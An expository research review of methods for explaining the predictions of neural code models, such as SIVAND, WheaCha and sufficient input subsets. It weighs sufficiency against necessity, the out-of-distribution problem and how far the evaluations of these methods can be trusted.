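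The rules in the table leave out evidence for other names. Removing the call from the real `addItem` method left the log message, which is sufficient on its own for the prediction `addItem`, but the network predicted `retQueue`. Wang and colleagues explain that the message was too weak a signal to outweigh the statement that calls `retQueue()`.

Competition of this kind can also make WheaCha miss a cue that the prediction needs. A model might add up points for each name, giving `addItem` 4 points from the call and 2 from the message, and `retQueue` 5 from another statement. In the full method, `addItem` scores 6 to 5, so deleting either of its cues would change the prediction. But in an otherwise empty method, either cue is enough to predict `addItem`, because no other name gets points. The call and the message therefore each meet WheaCha's first three conditions, and the wheat is whichever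 has fewer tokens. ddmin would also return just one of them. To show that the prediction needs both cues, one would have to delete each separately from the full method.

### What a sufficient fragment does establish

The best defence of SIVAND is that it answers a different question: what can the model do without? If we remove everything outside $f$ from the program, what remains is $f$ itself:

$$p \setminus (p \setminus f) = f.$$

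A part $f$ of a program is sufficient for a prediction exactly when the rest of the program, taken as a whole, is *not* necessary. Rabin and colleagues establish that the rest is unnecessary in this sense when they write that code2vec "certainly did not need" the Android features of the `onCreate` method.

The reduced program refutes the claim that code2vec needs `setContentView` to recognise this `onCreate` method. Deleting one clue at a time would be less convincing, because the remaining Android clues could make up for the missing one, whereas SIVAND removes them all together. But the reduced program doesn't refute the weaker claim that `setContentView` contributed to the prediction.

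A researcher could learn more by also testing the deleted code. After ddmin returns $f$, one more query shows what the model predicts for $p \setminus f$. In the invented example, this separates all three rules. If only the call matters, the prediction changes without it. If either cue is enough, the message preserves the prediction. If both are needed, ddmin has already returned both. When the deleted code preserves the prediction, the researcher can reduce that code to find the second piece of evidence, then test what is left for a third.

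This would add little to the roughly 350 candidates that SIVAND already tries for a method, though for models such as code2vec the remaining code would have to parse. A changed prediction would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there is no backup evidence or that competing evidence outweighed it, as happened to the log message.

Outside research on code, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) also covers sufficiency and necessity together, along with explanations that fall between the two.

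### Counterfactual explanations

One can also look for a small edit that changes a prediction, rather than code that preserves it. Cito, Dillig and colleagues do this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021). Their method hides a few tokens, uses a masked language model (trained to fill in blanks) to generate replacements, and checks whether the prediction changes. It searches systematically for small sets of tokens whose replacement changes the prediction. They replace tokens instead of deleting them so that the edited program still looks like natural code.

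In the invented example, if either cue is enough for the prediction, ddmin keeps only one, but the smallest edit that changes the prediction must alter both. If the prediction requires both cues, ddmin keeps both, but altering one is enough to change the prediction. A researcher with both results could therefore tell the two cases apart.

A replacement can change the prediction because it removes the old tokens or because it adds new ones. If `remove` replaces `add`, the input loses evidence for `addItem` and gains evidence for `removeItem`. A changed prediction shows that the difference between the two words affects the prediction, but not that `add` was necessary, since a neutral word in the same place might have left the prediction unchanged.

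Which code the model used may not matter much to a developer, because a counterfactual shows which edit would make a warning go away. Cito and colleagues tested their method on three models at Facebook that assess proposed code changes. One predicts whether a change will make the software slower, another deals with screenshots in test plans, and the third detects the spread of untrusted data. In a study, three engineers found the explanations useful in 83% of cases and could tell correct predictions from false alarms in 86%. The explanations also matched the reasons human experts gave in over 90% of the sample. However, the study had very few participants, and an explanation that matches human reasoning could be persuasive even if the model had relied on something else.

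### Patterns across programs

A fragment that preserves a prediction in an otherwise empty method may fail to do so in ordinary code. Wang and Wang (2023), in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, therefore look for patterns that preserve it in many different programs. Their tool, PATIC, has four steps:

1. **Abstract.** It takes programs for which the model predicts the same name and removes statements that the prediction doesn't need. The result for each program is a "seed".
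2. **Mutate.** It inserts, deletes and renames nodes in the seed's syntax tree to find similar fragments with the same prediction.
3. **Concretize.** It adds other statements around these fragments to build full programs, and keeps those for which the prediction stays the same.
4. **Summarize.** It infers a grammar, a set of rules for generating code, that describes the programs it kept.

For code2vec and code2seq, the seeds had 15.6 tokens on average, and almost all had very few statements. In one example, code2seq correctly names two methods `saveBitmapToFile`. Both call `compress` on a bitmap to write it to a file, but neither seed contains this call. The remaining statements close a stream or report success or failure. The prediction also depends on the header, since changing the parameter type from `Bitmap` to `Image` changed the prediction for both seeds.

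The mutations reveal more than deletion alone. In one mutated fragment, the text `"save to file succeeded"` had to be an argument of a method call for code2seq to keep its prediction. When the researchers assigned the text to a string variable instead, the model predicted a different name. So the prediction depended on the text's role in the program as well as its wording.

Wang and Wang say that the absence of `compress` casts "serious doubts" on what code2seq has learned. But the call may have been redundant evidence that the reduction happened to remove. They also describe every statement in the two seeds as necessary, but they have shown this only within the seeds, because they don't remove the statements from the full methods. Both researchers also co-wrote *WheaCha*, which criticises this kind of inference in SIVAND.

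The third step improves on testing a fragment alone. In two of the programs that PATIC built, the surrounding code had a different control flow and had nothing to do with saving bitmaps, yet code2seq still predicted `saveBitmapToFile`. Wang and Wang report a "strong tendency" for predictions to stay the same after such additions. The grammar describes only the successful programs, though, so it doesn't show how often the pattern fails. Wang and Wang also show that their algorithm finds the complete pattern only if the model satisfies a monotonicity property, which neural networks don't necessarily do.

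Wang and Wang's attack on the two models provides some evidence about necessity. They focused small edits on the seed statements in the original programs, without changing what the programs do. For every correctly predicted test method in three datasets, they found an edit of at most two changes to the syntax tree that altered the prediction. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *WheaCha* that removing SIVAND's fragments almost never affects the prediction, because a seed is also a fragment that preserves the prediction. The edits may have changed predictions through the code they added rather than the evidence they disrupted. Making the same edits outside the seeds would help to test this.

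## Do reduced programs explain anything if the model was never trained on code like them?

Code2vec was trained on complete Java methods, but near the end of a reduction it predicts names for code like `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. Such code is out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The model always outputs the closest name in its vocabulary, whatever the input. An unchanged prediction may therefore show only how the network behaves on strange input, not what led to its prediction for the full method.

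How serious this problem is depends partly on how many answers the model can give. Code2vec predicts names from a very large vocabulary, so a meaningless fragment is unlikely to get the name `onCreate` unless something in it points to that name. A vulnerability detector has only two possible answers, and if it happens to label most strange code "vulnerable", a reducer can delete almost anything from a vulnerable program without changing the label.

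A reducer can also keep tokens that the model didn't use as evidence. It keeps any token whose deletion changes the prediction, but the deletion may have changed the prediction only by making the code less like the model's training data.

### Questions reduced to a single word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, described this problem two years before researchers began reducing programs for code models. Their procedure, input reduction, uses gradients to estimate which word matters least to the model's confidence, removes it, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. They also tried several alternative deletions at each step to find shorter inputs.

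Feng and colleagues tested one model on each of three tasks. In SQuAD, the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. In SNLI, it predicts whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI.

One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla used money from John Jacob Astor. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still selected "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, the reduced SQuAD questions had 2.27 words, and the model's confidence in its answers fell only slightly.

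The researchers then gave the original inputs to one group of people and the reduced inputs to another. In another test, people saw an original input with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by random deletion, and chose the version they preferred. The SQuAD figures in the first two columns are F1 scores, which measure how much a person's answer overlaps with the correct one. All other figures are percentages.

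| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced | Preferred to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, "neither" | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

Except in VQA, people liked the reduced versions about as much as random ones, or less. Feng and colleagues conclude that the reduced examples don't contain enough information to support any answer. That is too strong for SNLI, where people still averaged 47% accuracy across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing. Also, even when a question is reduced to "did", the model still has the whole paragraph. If a paragraph has only one likely answer, a model may need very little of the question to find it.

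The human scores show only that people can get little information from these fragments. The fragments might still contain evidence that a network can use.

### Overconfidence and shifting importance

Feng and colleagues blame the results partly on overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct answer on normal questions, but doesn't teach it to assign low confidence to answers on nonsense. To check whether the model had trained for too long, they also reduced questions with versions of the SQuAD model saved throughout training, and earlier versions gave similar results.

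In another example, the model reads a paragraph giving the practice sites of two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, and correctly answers "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Input reduction removes "Broncos" first. The question no longer identifies a team, but the model gives the same answer and stays about 90% confident.

The objection about strange inputs is weak here because the rest of the question is intact, so this one deletion is good evidence that the model didn't need the team's name. Once the question is reduced to "did practice Super?", it is much less certain that the model didn't need the other missing words. The early steps of a reduction therefore deserve more trust than the final ones. In the `onCreate` example, code2vec's prediction stayed the same when `@Override` was removed and most of the method was still there, which is better evidence than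 getting the same prediction from the last line.

The other cause they identify is that the importance of the remaining words shifts during the reduction. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next. Deleting a word can leave the model's confidence almost unchanged but greatly change how that confidence depends on the other words, so the words left at the end may not be the ones that mattered most at the start.

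To reduce the overconfidence, Feng and colleagues made reduced versions of all the training examples and trained the models further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big).$$

The first sum rewards the model $f$ for giving high probability to the correct answer $y$ on an ordinary input $x$. In the second sum, $\tilde{x}$ is a reduced input and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. This sum rewards high entropy on reduced inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

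After this fine-tuning, the average length of a reduced SQuAD question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly, from 77.41 to 78.03. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". People's F1 score on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 31.72 to 51.61. Effects on the other tasks were smaller, and human accuracy on SNLI's "neither" label fell by two points. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same length did not lengthen the reduced examples.

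Two SQuAD models with almost the same accuracy can have reduced questions of very different lengths. The length must depend partly on how a model has learned to treat fragments, which its accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't determine. Fine-tuning may also have made the model use more words of the full question. Either way, the longer fragments are evidence about the fine-tuned model, not the original one. Similarly, the share of a program that SIVAND can delete depends partly on how the model treats fragments, so it isn't a clean measure of how much code the model uses.

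### When meaningless fragments are real patterns

A fragment that looks meaningless can still be a reliable clue. Carter, Jain and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), mainly using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. For each photo, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, until only 5% of the pixels remained. The networks classified the remaining pixels about as accurately as the full photos. Four people given the same task averaged 19.2% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

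To check whether this happened only because the inputs were unfamiliar to the networks, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone. They then tested these networks on remnants of photos not used in training. The table shows the results for one type of network, ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.17% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 94.76% |
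| Full | Random 5% | 10.08% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 94.96% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.27% |

In the third row, a network trained on full photos does no better than guessing on random pixels. It therefore doesn't give the right answer for just any fragment, which rules out the simplest version of the objection.

The experiment in the fourth row is meant to separate a shortcut in the dataset from an artefact of odd inputs. The new networks were trained on the remnants, so the remnants are normal inputs for them. If the remnants had only triggered a quirk of the original network, a new network should have learned little from them that works on new photos. It did as well as a network trained on full photos, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photos, a network trained on 10%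 of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on full images.

They point out that Feng and colleagues did not check for such patterns, but one of that study's results suggests that some of its fragments contain them. A model with a different architecture made the same prediction on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI sentences. Earlier research had also found that the second sentence in an SNLI pair is often enough to predict the label. A fragment like "dancing" may therefore be a real, if superficial, clue.

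One weakness of the test by Carter and colleagues is that a retrained model can also learn from the *positions* of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes about a related test. This could matter even more here, because the original network's prediction determines which pixels stay. If the selection tended to keep pixels on the left for aeroplanes and on the right for ships, a new network could tell the two apart without using the colours. Random selection can't reveal the label this way, and it led to an accuracy of only 51%. Some of the gap between 51% and 95% may therefore come from the selection, and training a network on the positions alone would show how much.

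The remnants also didn't transfer well between networks trained on full photos. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues explain that the dataset contains many usable patterns and each network learns different ones. The low accuracy could also mean that the remnants were partly tailored to the first network's peculiarities.

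Even without these problems, the test could show only that the remnants contain enough information to predict the label, not that the original network relied on them in the full photo.

Training a new code2vec on SIVAND's reduced methods would have the same weakness, since SIVAND keeps whatever supports the predicted name. A simpler check for the `onCreate` shortcut would be to count how many complete methods call a method with their own name. If many do, copying the name is a real pattern in the dataset.

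### Valid code can still be strange

The most direct remedy is to restrict which programs the reducer can submit to the model. P2IM's compile check and SIVAND's parse check exclude broken syntax, but valid code can still be very different from the training data. For example, the reduced `onCreate` line parses, and the reduced buffer-overflow function from Juliet compiles despite its endless empty loop.

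Another approach is to fill the gaps with plausible text, as Cito and colleagues do when they search for counterfactual explanations of code models. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared this with four other ways of removing words from English sentences. When they removed random words, the models regularly lost over ten points more accuracy with averaging over plausible replacements than with the best method. Perhaps the replacements brought in evidence for other answers.

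For one model, deleting words outright, as SIVAND does with tokens, was also up to 4.72 points worse than leaving them in place but hiding them from the model's attention mechanism. Since the same words were missing in both cases, part of a deletion's effect on a prediction comes from how the words are removed.

### Retraining on incomplete inputs

Another approach is to retrain the model on reduced inputs rather than make those inputs more normal. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea to test methods that rank pixels by importance. A common test is to remove the highest-ranked pixels and see whether accuracy falls, but it may fall just because the altered images are unlike the training images. The paper's benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the pixels from both the training and the test images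 and trains new networks from scratch.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour cut one network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for fairly accurate predictions, and most of the first network's drop came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

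But a retrained network is a different model, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. It has new weights and was trained on different data, so it may rely on features the original ignored, or do without features the original needed. Its behavior therefore may not explain a prediction the original model made.

One of their own experiments illustrates the problem. They generated examples that each consist of 16 numbers,

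$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive. Only four of the 16 numbers contain $z$, because the other entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are zero. All 16 contain the same disturbance $\eta$, in fixed proportions given by $\mathbf{d}$, and a little noise $\epsilon$. When Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve numbers without $z$ from the inputs of a trained linear model, its accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they started removing the other four.

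The paper treats the fall in accuracy without retraining as misleading, because it makes twelve uninformative numbers look important. That is fair as a statement about the data, but the original model did use those numbers. They contain no $z$, but they contain $\eta$, so a linear model trained on all 16 numbers can use them to cancel the disturbance in the four that matter. A retrained model can cancel it using only those four. The test without retraining is therefore the better measure here of what the original model used.

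*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction more generally, saying that ROAR indicates which features are important in the dataset more than which ones a particular model relies on. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show how much the two can differ. They blurred the importance maps that ROAR evaluates. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it, yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

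This is probably because blurring makes the removed area more compact. On a dataset of bird photos, networks retrained with half of the pixels missing reached 71% accuracy when those pixels were chosen at random, but 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Both patterns were chosen without using the model, but scattered gaps leave more of the bird recognisable. Code might behave similarly, since a deleted statement is harder to guess from its surroundings than the same number of scattered tokens.

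### WheaCha's retraining check

Wang and colleagues adapted ROAR to code and tried to get around the problem that the retrained model is not the one being explained. They retrained each model on its original data plus programs like the ones their tool submits during a search, then compared the wheat found using the retrained model with the wheat found using the original. If the two are the same, they argue, the wheat explains the original model's prediction too, and unfamiliar input can't be the reason for the result.

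To label the new training programs, the researchers recruited 458 students and 84 professional developers, who judged whether each fragment fitted the label of the program it came from. A fragment kept that label only if two people accepted it. Rejected fragments got a new label that did not occur in the original data.

The ranges below cover six combinations of model and dataset. They show how often retraining left the explanation unchanged.

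| Method | Same fragment | Same code, different details | Entirely different |
|---|---|---|---|
| WheaCha | 92.5–97.3% | 1.7–4.3% | 0.8–3.9% |
| SIVAND | 37.8–46.2% | 23.9–36.7% | 21.4–35.2% |

WheaCha's result is reassuring. If its fragments had depended on accidental behaviour that the models never learned from data, training the models on fragments should have changed more of those fragments. The result also differs greatly from the CIFAR-10 result, where even a second network of the same type could not classify most of the remnants.

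However, the check favours WheaCha. WheaCha's own procedure generated the added programs, starting from the statements that contain the wheat. Training on the accepted programs taught the model to give such fragments the full program's label, which is the behaviour WheaCha then looks for. Wang and colleagues say the programs also resemble SIVAND's candidates, but they did not use SIVAND to generate them.

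The labelling may also have been less careful than the number of participants suggests. The researchers added about 1.94 million programs in total. If each program received two judgements, the 542 participants would have had to make more than 7,000 each.

Wang and colleagues take SIVAND's low figures as strong evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort its explanations. But when a method contains several sufficient fragments, a slight change in the model can alter an early step in SIVAND's reduction and lead it to a different fragment, even if both versions of the model treat fragments sensibly. WheaCha always looks for the shortest sufficient fragment, which should make it more stable. A control would be to retrain the models on the original data with a different random seed and count how many of SIVAND's fragments change. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the instability comes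 from unfamiliar inputs.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a reason that fragments might never have been out of distribution. If a model learns only small, local patterns even from complete programs, a fragment that contains such a pattern resembles what the model learned in training. That would explain their results, but it assumes that the models rely on local patterns, which is what they were using the fragments to establish.

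### What should a model predict for a fragment?

Hase and colleagues reject the usual argument against strange inputs. They argue that if removing words from an input lowers a trained model's confidence, the removal must have caused the drop, since nothing else has changed. How the model would have responded if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model.

They themselves object that the result may mislead people, who expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned from data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a "mask" token. The model never saw this token in training, so its output, and any explanation based on that output, would reflect accidents such as the random starting values of its weights.

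They propose training models on incomplete inputs from the beginning. For every training example, they add a copy with between 50% and 95% of its tokens removed at random, and keep the original label. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. When tokens were missing, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much confidence a model loses when it receives only the best small selection of tokens that a random search could find. On SNLI, ordinary models lost no confidence, while models trained on incomplete inputs lost about 15 points. Fragments that seemed sufficient were therefore much harder to find for models that had learned from fragments. But on the four other datasets in their main comparison, the two kinds of model differed by less than five points, so unfamiliarity with incomplete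 inputs doesn't always make a large difference.

Carter and colleagues similarly dropped a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point on ordinary photos but rose by five on distorted ones, and its sufficient fragments became larger.

The advantage over ROAR is that developers can use the newly trained model, so the explanations are about the model people rely on. But the method doesn't help with a model that already exists, especially a proprietary one. Hase and colleagues also concede that random starting values may still influence the explanations.

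A deeper difficulty is that these remedies teach models different answers for the same kind of input. For the statement `log("Add item;");` from the `addItem` method, Hase and colleagues would train the model to predict `addItem`, Feng and colleagues would train it to be unsure if the statement was the output of a reduction, and Wang and colleagues would ask two people. Each choice changes which fragments are sufficient, and all of them make fragments part of the training data. Making reduced programs familiar to the model therefore doesn't settle what it *should* predict for them, and the fragments that a reducer finds afterwards partly reflect the researchers' choice.

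### Is tolerance of broken code the finding?

Rabin and colleagues consider their result stronger because the model's predictions survive even when the reduced programs look strange. Researchers began applying language models to software because source code, like ordinary text, has repetitive and predictable patterns, a property they call naturalness. One might therefore expect a model trained on natural code to have trouble with unnatural code. Earlier studies kept their simplified programs natural, but SIVAND omits this constraint by design.

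If this is read as a claim about what the models do with broken code, the out-of-distribution objection does not apply, because the claim is about strange inputs. It also matters in practice, because a tool that confidently names a meaningless fragment gives its user no warning that something is wrong with the input.

The objection does apply to their broader conclusion that the models rely little on a function's overall structure. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuning shows that a model's behavior on fragments can change a great deal while its accuracy on complete inputs stays the same, so one can't simply infer its behavior on complete programs from its behavior on broken ones. To test whether code2vec uses a method's structure, one would have to change the structure of complete, ordinary methods and keep the names unchanged.

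A model's tolerance of incomplete code can be useful. A tool that suggests names while a programmer is typing often receives unfinished methods, so it needs to work on them.

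## Do different reducers give the same answer, and can the answer be checked?

Two reducers can start with the same model and the same method and still leave different code. In the SIVAND study, Rabin and colleagues reduced a Java method that code2vec correctly names `main`. Deleting nodes of the syntax tree left an empty method:

```
void f(String args) {}
```

Deleting characters left this:

```
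d f(Sg[]r){em.s(C.D,"");Main(r);}
```

The first result suggests that code2vec predicts `main` from the method's signature (the return type and parameters in the header). The second suggests that it copies the name from the call to `Main`, much as it seemed to copy `onCreate`. The headers also differ. The tree reducer kept the words `String` and `args` but dropped the array brackets, while the character reducer kept the brackets but cut the words to `Sg` and `r`.

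In the later study of SIVAND-Perses, Rabin and colleagues compared three reducers, again on a method called `main` but with code2seq as the model. Character-level reduction kept the identifier `Main` in the body, token-level reduction kept the argument `args`, and Perses kept the signature.

### Complementary explanations or an arbitrary choice?

Rabin and colleagues treat such results as multiple explanations of one prediction that together make the model more transparent. This view has some merit. The empty method shows that code2vec can make the prediction without anything in the body, including `Main`, as long as the header contains `String args`. The other fragment shows that it can make the prediction without the words `String` and `args`, as long as the body calls `Main`. It takes both reduced programs to show that the method contains at least two largely separate pieces of evidence.

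But someone who runs only one reducer sees one fragment and has no sign that another exists. Rabin and colleagues recommend SIVAND to programmers without a background in machine learning because "the reduced input programs speak for themselves". A programmer who saw only the empty method would get a very different idea of code2vec from one who saw only the call to `Main`. A single reduced program is therefore better described as an arbitrary choice among several.

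The disagreement also affects conclusions about whole groups of methods. The table shows code2vec's key features for three method names, where a key feature is a token that appears in at least half of the reduced programs for a name.

| Name | Token-level ddmin | Perses |
|---|---|---|
| `hashCode` | `int`, `hashCode`, `0`, `result`, `null` | `int`, `Override`, `result`, `final`, `prime` |
| `toString` | `String`, `if`, `toString`, `sb` | `String`, `Override`, `StringBuilder`, `sb`, `return` |
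| `onCreate` | `void`, `savedInstanceState`, `Bundle`, `onCreate`, `if` | `void`, `savedInstanceState`, `super`, `onCreate` |

With ddmin, code2vec appears to recognise `hashCode` and `toString` by copying the name from the body. With Perses, those names no longer appear in either list, and code2vec seems to recognise `hashCode` by a common template and `toString` by the use of a `StringBuilder`. The `onCreate` row fits poorly with the best-known SIVAND example, in which character-level reduction removed `super` and `savedInstanceState`. Perses kept both in at least half of its `onCreate` programs, though the grammar may have protected them in some cases.

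Across all ten names that Rabin and colleagues studied, the two reducers together found 63 distinct key features for code2vec, and both found 33 of them. For code2seq, both found 19 of 44. Some of the shared tokens are return types such as `void`, which Java requires whether or not the model uses them, so the reducers' results probably overlap less on the tokens the model relies on than these counts suggest.

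### The settings that change the result

The unit of deletion explains part of the disagreement about `main`. A tree reducer can delete a name or keep it, but it can't shorten `args` to `r`. A character reducer can, but it also leaves letters that seem irrelevant to the name `main`, such as the `em` in the second fragment, presumably left over from `System`. Deleting the `e` gives code that still parses, so if the reducer ran to completion, this deletion must have changed the prediction. The prediction had probably become so unstable by then that almost any edit could change it.

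When several fragments are sufficient, the search order affects which one ddmin returns, because it takes the first one that passes. Two runs of the same reducer, one from the left and one from the right, would check for this. If the results differ, neither is the only sufficient fragment.

Whether a reduced program must parse or compile also affects how much code remains, so when two studies use different rules, a difference in the size of their reduced programs doesn't show that one model needs more evidence than the other.

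The oracle can also require a minimum confidence, accepting a candidate $q$ only if the model still makes the original prediction with a probability of at least $\tau$. The `onCreate` reduction, of which Rabin and colleagues print nine steps, shows how much this can affect the result. For each minimum, the table gives the last printed program before the probability first falls below it.

| Minimum $\tau$ | Last printed program | Probability |
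|---|---|---|
| None | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte); View(s); }` | 0.98 |

With a minimum of 0.9, part of the Android call `setContentView` remains, and a researcher might conclude that code2vec uses it. The same sequence of deletions with no minimum suggests that code2vec only copies a name. A real run wouldn't simply stop at these points, because a reducer tries other deletions when one fails and might still remove `View`.

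Now suppose the minimum is 0.75. The final program meets it, with a probability of 0.79. But the probability falls to 0.62 and 0.46 along the way, so a reducer that must stay at or above 0.75 at every step can't take that path. With a stricter oracle, a reducer can therefore miss a small fragment that the oracle would have accepted.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, build the minimum confidence into their definition and look for several fragments instead of one. They call each fragment a sufficient input subset. Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence in its decision for an input $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same input with everything outside $S$ masked. The method looks for separate subsets $S_1, \ldots, S_K$ such that

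$$f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad f(x_R) < \tau,$$

where $R$ is whatever remains outside all the subsets. Ideally, no smaller part of any $S_k$ would reach $\tau$ either. An exhaustive search would take too long, so the algorithm approximates this:

1. Mask the token whose loss lowers the confidence least. Repeat until every token is masked, and record the order.
2. Starting from the fully masked input, restore the tokens in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored tokens are the first subset.
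3. Mask this subset in the original input and repeat the search on the rest. Stop when the rest no longer reaches $\tau$.

Step 1 continues to the end because the confidence can fall below $\tau$ and recover, as it did in the `onCreate` reduction, where it moved between 0.46 and 0.86. The search can therefore find small fragments that it would miss if it stopped at the first drop below $\tau$.

Each subset is 1-minimal with masking in place of deletion, meaning that masking any one of its tokens brings the confidence below $\tau$. When only $S_k$ was left in step 1, the algorithm tried masking each of its tokens and chose the one that lowered the confidence least. Even that choice must have brought the confidence below $\tau$, or step 2 would have stopped one token earlier. Masking any other token in $S_k$ would therefore also have brought it below $\tau$.

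Unlike ddmin, the stopping rule also guarantees that masking all the subsets together brings the confidence below $\tau$, so together they are necessary for the decision.

In the invented `addItem` method, where the two cues are a call and a log message, the algorithm would return two subsets if either cue is enough and one subset containing both if the model needs both. Carter and colleagues prove this for simple functions that behave like a logical "or" and "and". WheaCha returns the same fragment in both cases.

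The number of subsets can still be too low, because the algorithm doesn't allow them to overlap. Suppose the name `items` is sufficient together with `add`, and also together with `log`. Once the algorithm has masked `items` and `add`, `log` alone is not sufficient, so the algorithm misses the second combination. Carter and colleagues accept this restriction because it keeps the computation and the number of explanations manageable.

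One test used a recurrent network that predicts from a beer review how much the reviewer liked the aroma. In one enthusiastic review, the method found three separate groups of words that each led to a positive prediction. A single reduction would have found at most one of them.

If the model already reaches $\tau$ on a completely masked input, the algorithm returns nothing. Carter and colleagues argue that such a default decision is hard to attribute to any particular part of the input. Returning nothing seems more sensible than SIVAND's large reductions of bug-free functions.

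The main drawback for code is the number of queries. For a method of 76 tokens, finding the first order of deletions takes $76 + 75 + \cdots + 1 = 2{,}926$ queries, compared with about 350 candidates for SIVAND, though many of these queries can run in parallel. In their later work on images, Carter and colleagues used gradients to mask several pixels at a time. This is faster but may produce larger subsets, so the result depends on the search procedure here too.

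The method also needs a neutral value for masked tokens. Carter and colleagues use the average of the model's input vectors, which works for text but not directly for code2vec, which needs a syntax tree. In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied sufficient input subsets to code search and code summarization, but they trained models on the subsets to measure the models' performance.

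### What deletion can't isolate

Rabin and colleagues describe SIVAND as an extractive method, which picks out parts of the input and leaves the user to work out what the model does with them. They expect it to work when only a few features matter and those features aren't correlated, and they take the large reductions as a sign that their models meet these conditions. If a model relied on something like the number of lines, they expect that either the reducer couldn't shrink the program much or the user couldn't tell from the result which property mattered.

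How far a reducer can shrink a program depends on the detector's rule. Suppose a detector flags every function longer than 50 lines. The reducer stops at 51 lines, and the order of the search determines which lines remain. If the detector instead flags every function *shorter* than 50 lines, the reducer can delete nearly everything. The detector then seems to rely on the few remaining tokens as an extreme shortcut, although none of them matters.

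Such rules are plausible, since Weissberg and colleagues found that detectors respond to measurements like the number of loops. Comparing several reduced versions of the same function could help identify them. If the versions share only their length, the detector is probably relying on length.

Missing code is another problem, because many vulnerabilities come from a missing check. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that allocates memory and never checks whether the allocation succeeded. A detector that works correctly should respond to both the allocation and the missing check, but a reduced program can only contain the allocation. A detector that flags every allocation could leave the same fragment. Distinguishing the two detectors would require adding the check and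 seeing whether the warning disappears.

Deletion also keeps the remaining tokens in their original order, so it can't show whether the order matters. In the `mtime` example, both fragments use the variable before assigning it. Showing that the models respond to this order would require swapping the use and the assignment.

### Testing reducers with planted cues

Finding out which reducer is right requires a case where the correct answer is known. That answer must concern the features that influence the model's prediction, not those that determine the label in the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also draws this distinction.

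Carter and colleagues trained networks to predict whether certain proteins bind to a stretch of DNA, then compared the sufficient subsets with known binding patterns. Across 422 datasets, their subsets matched these patterns better than the fragments from other methods did. Carter and colleagues assume that networks this accurate must have learned these patterns. That is plausible, but a network could also have used other parts of the sequence that tend to occur near the binding site.

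Planting a cue during training avoids this assumption. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers. They inserted new, artificial tokens into copies of real texts and set the labels according to these tokens. Adding the copies made the original training data 20% larger.

They then checked that the models had learned the cue. On new texts where only the cue predicted the label, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing.

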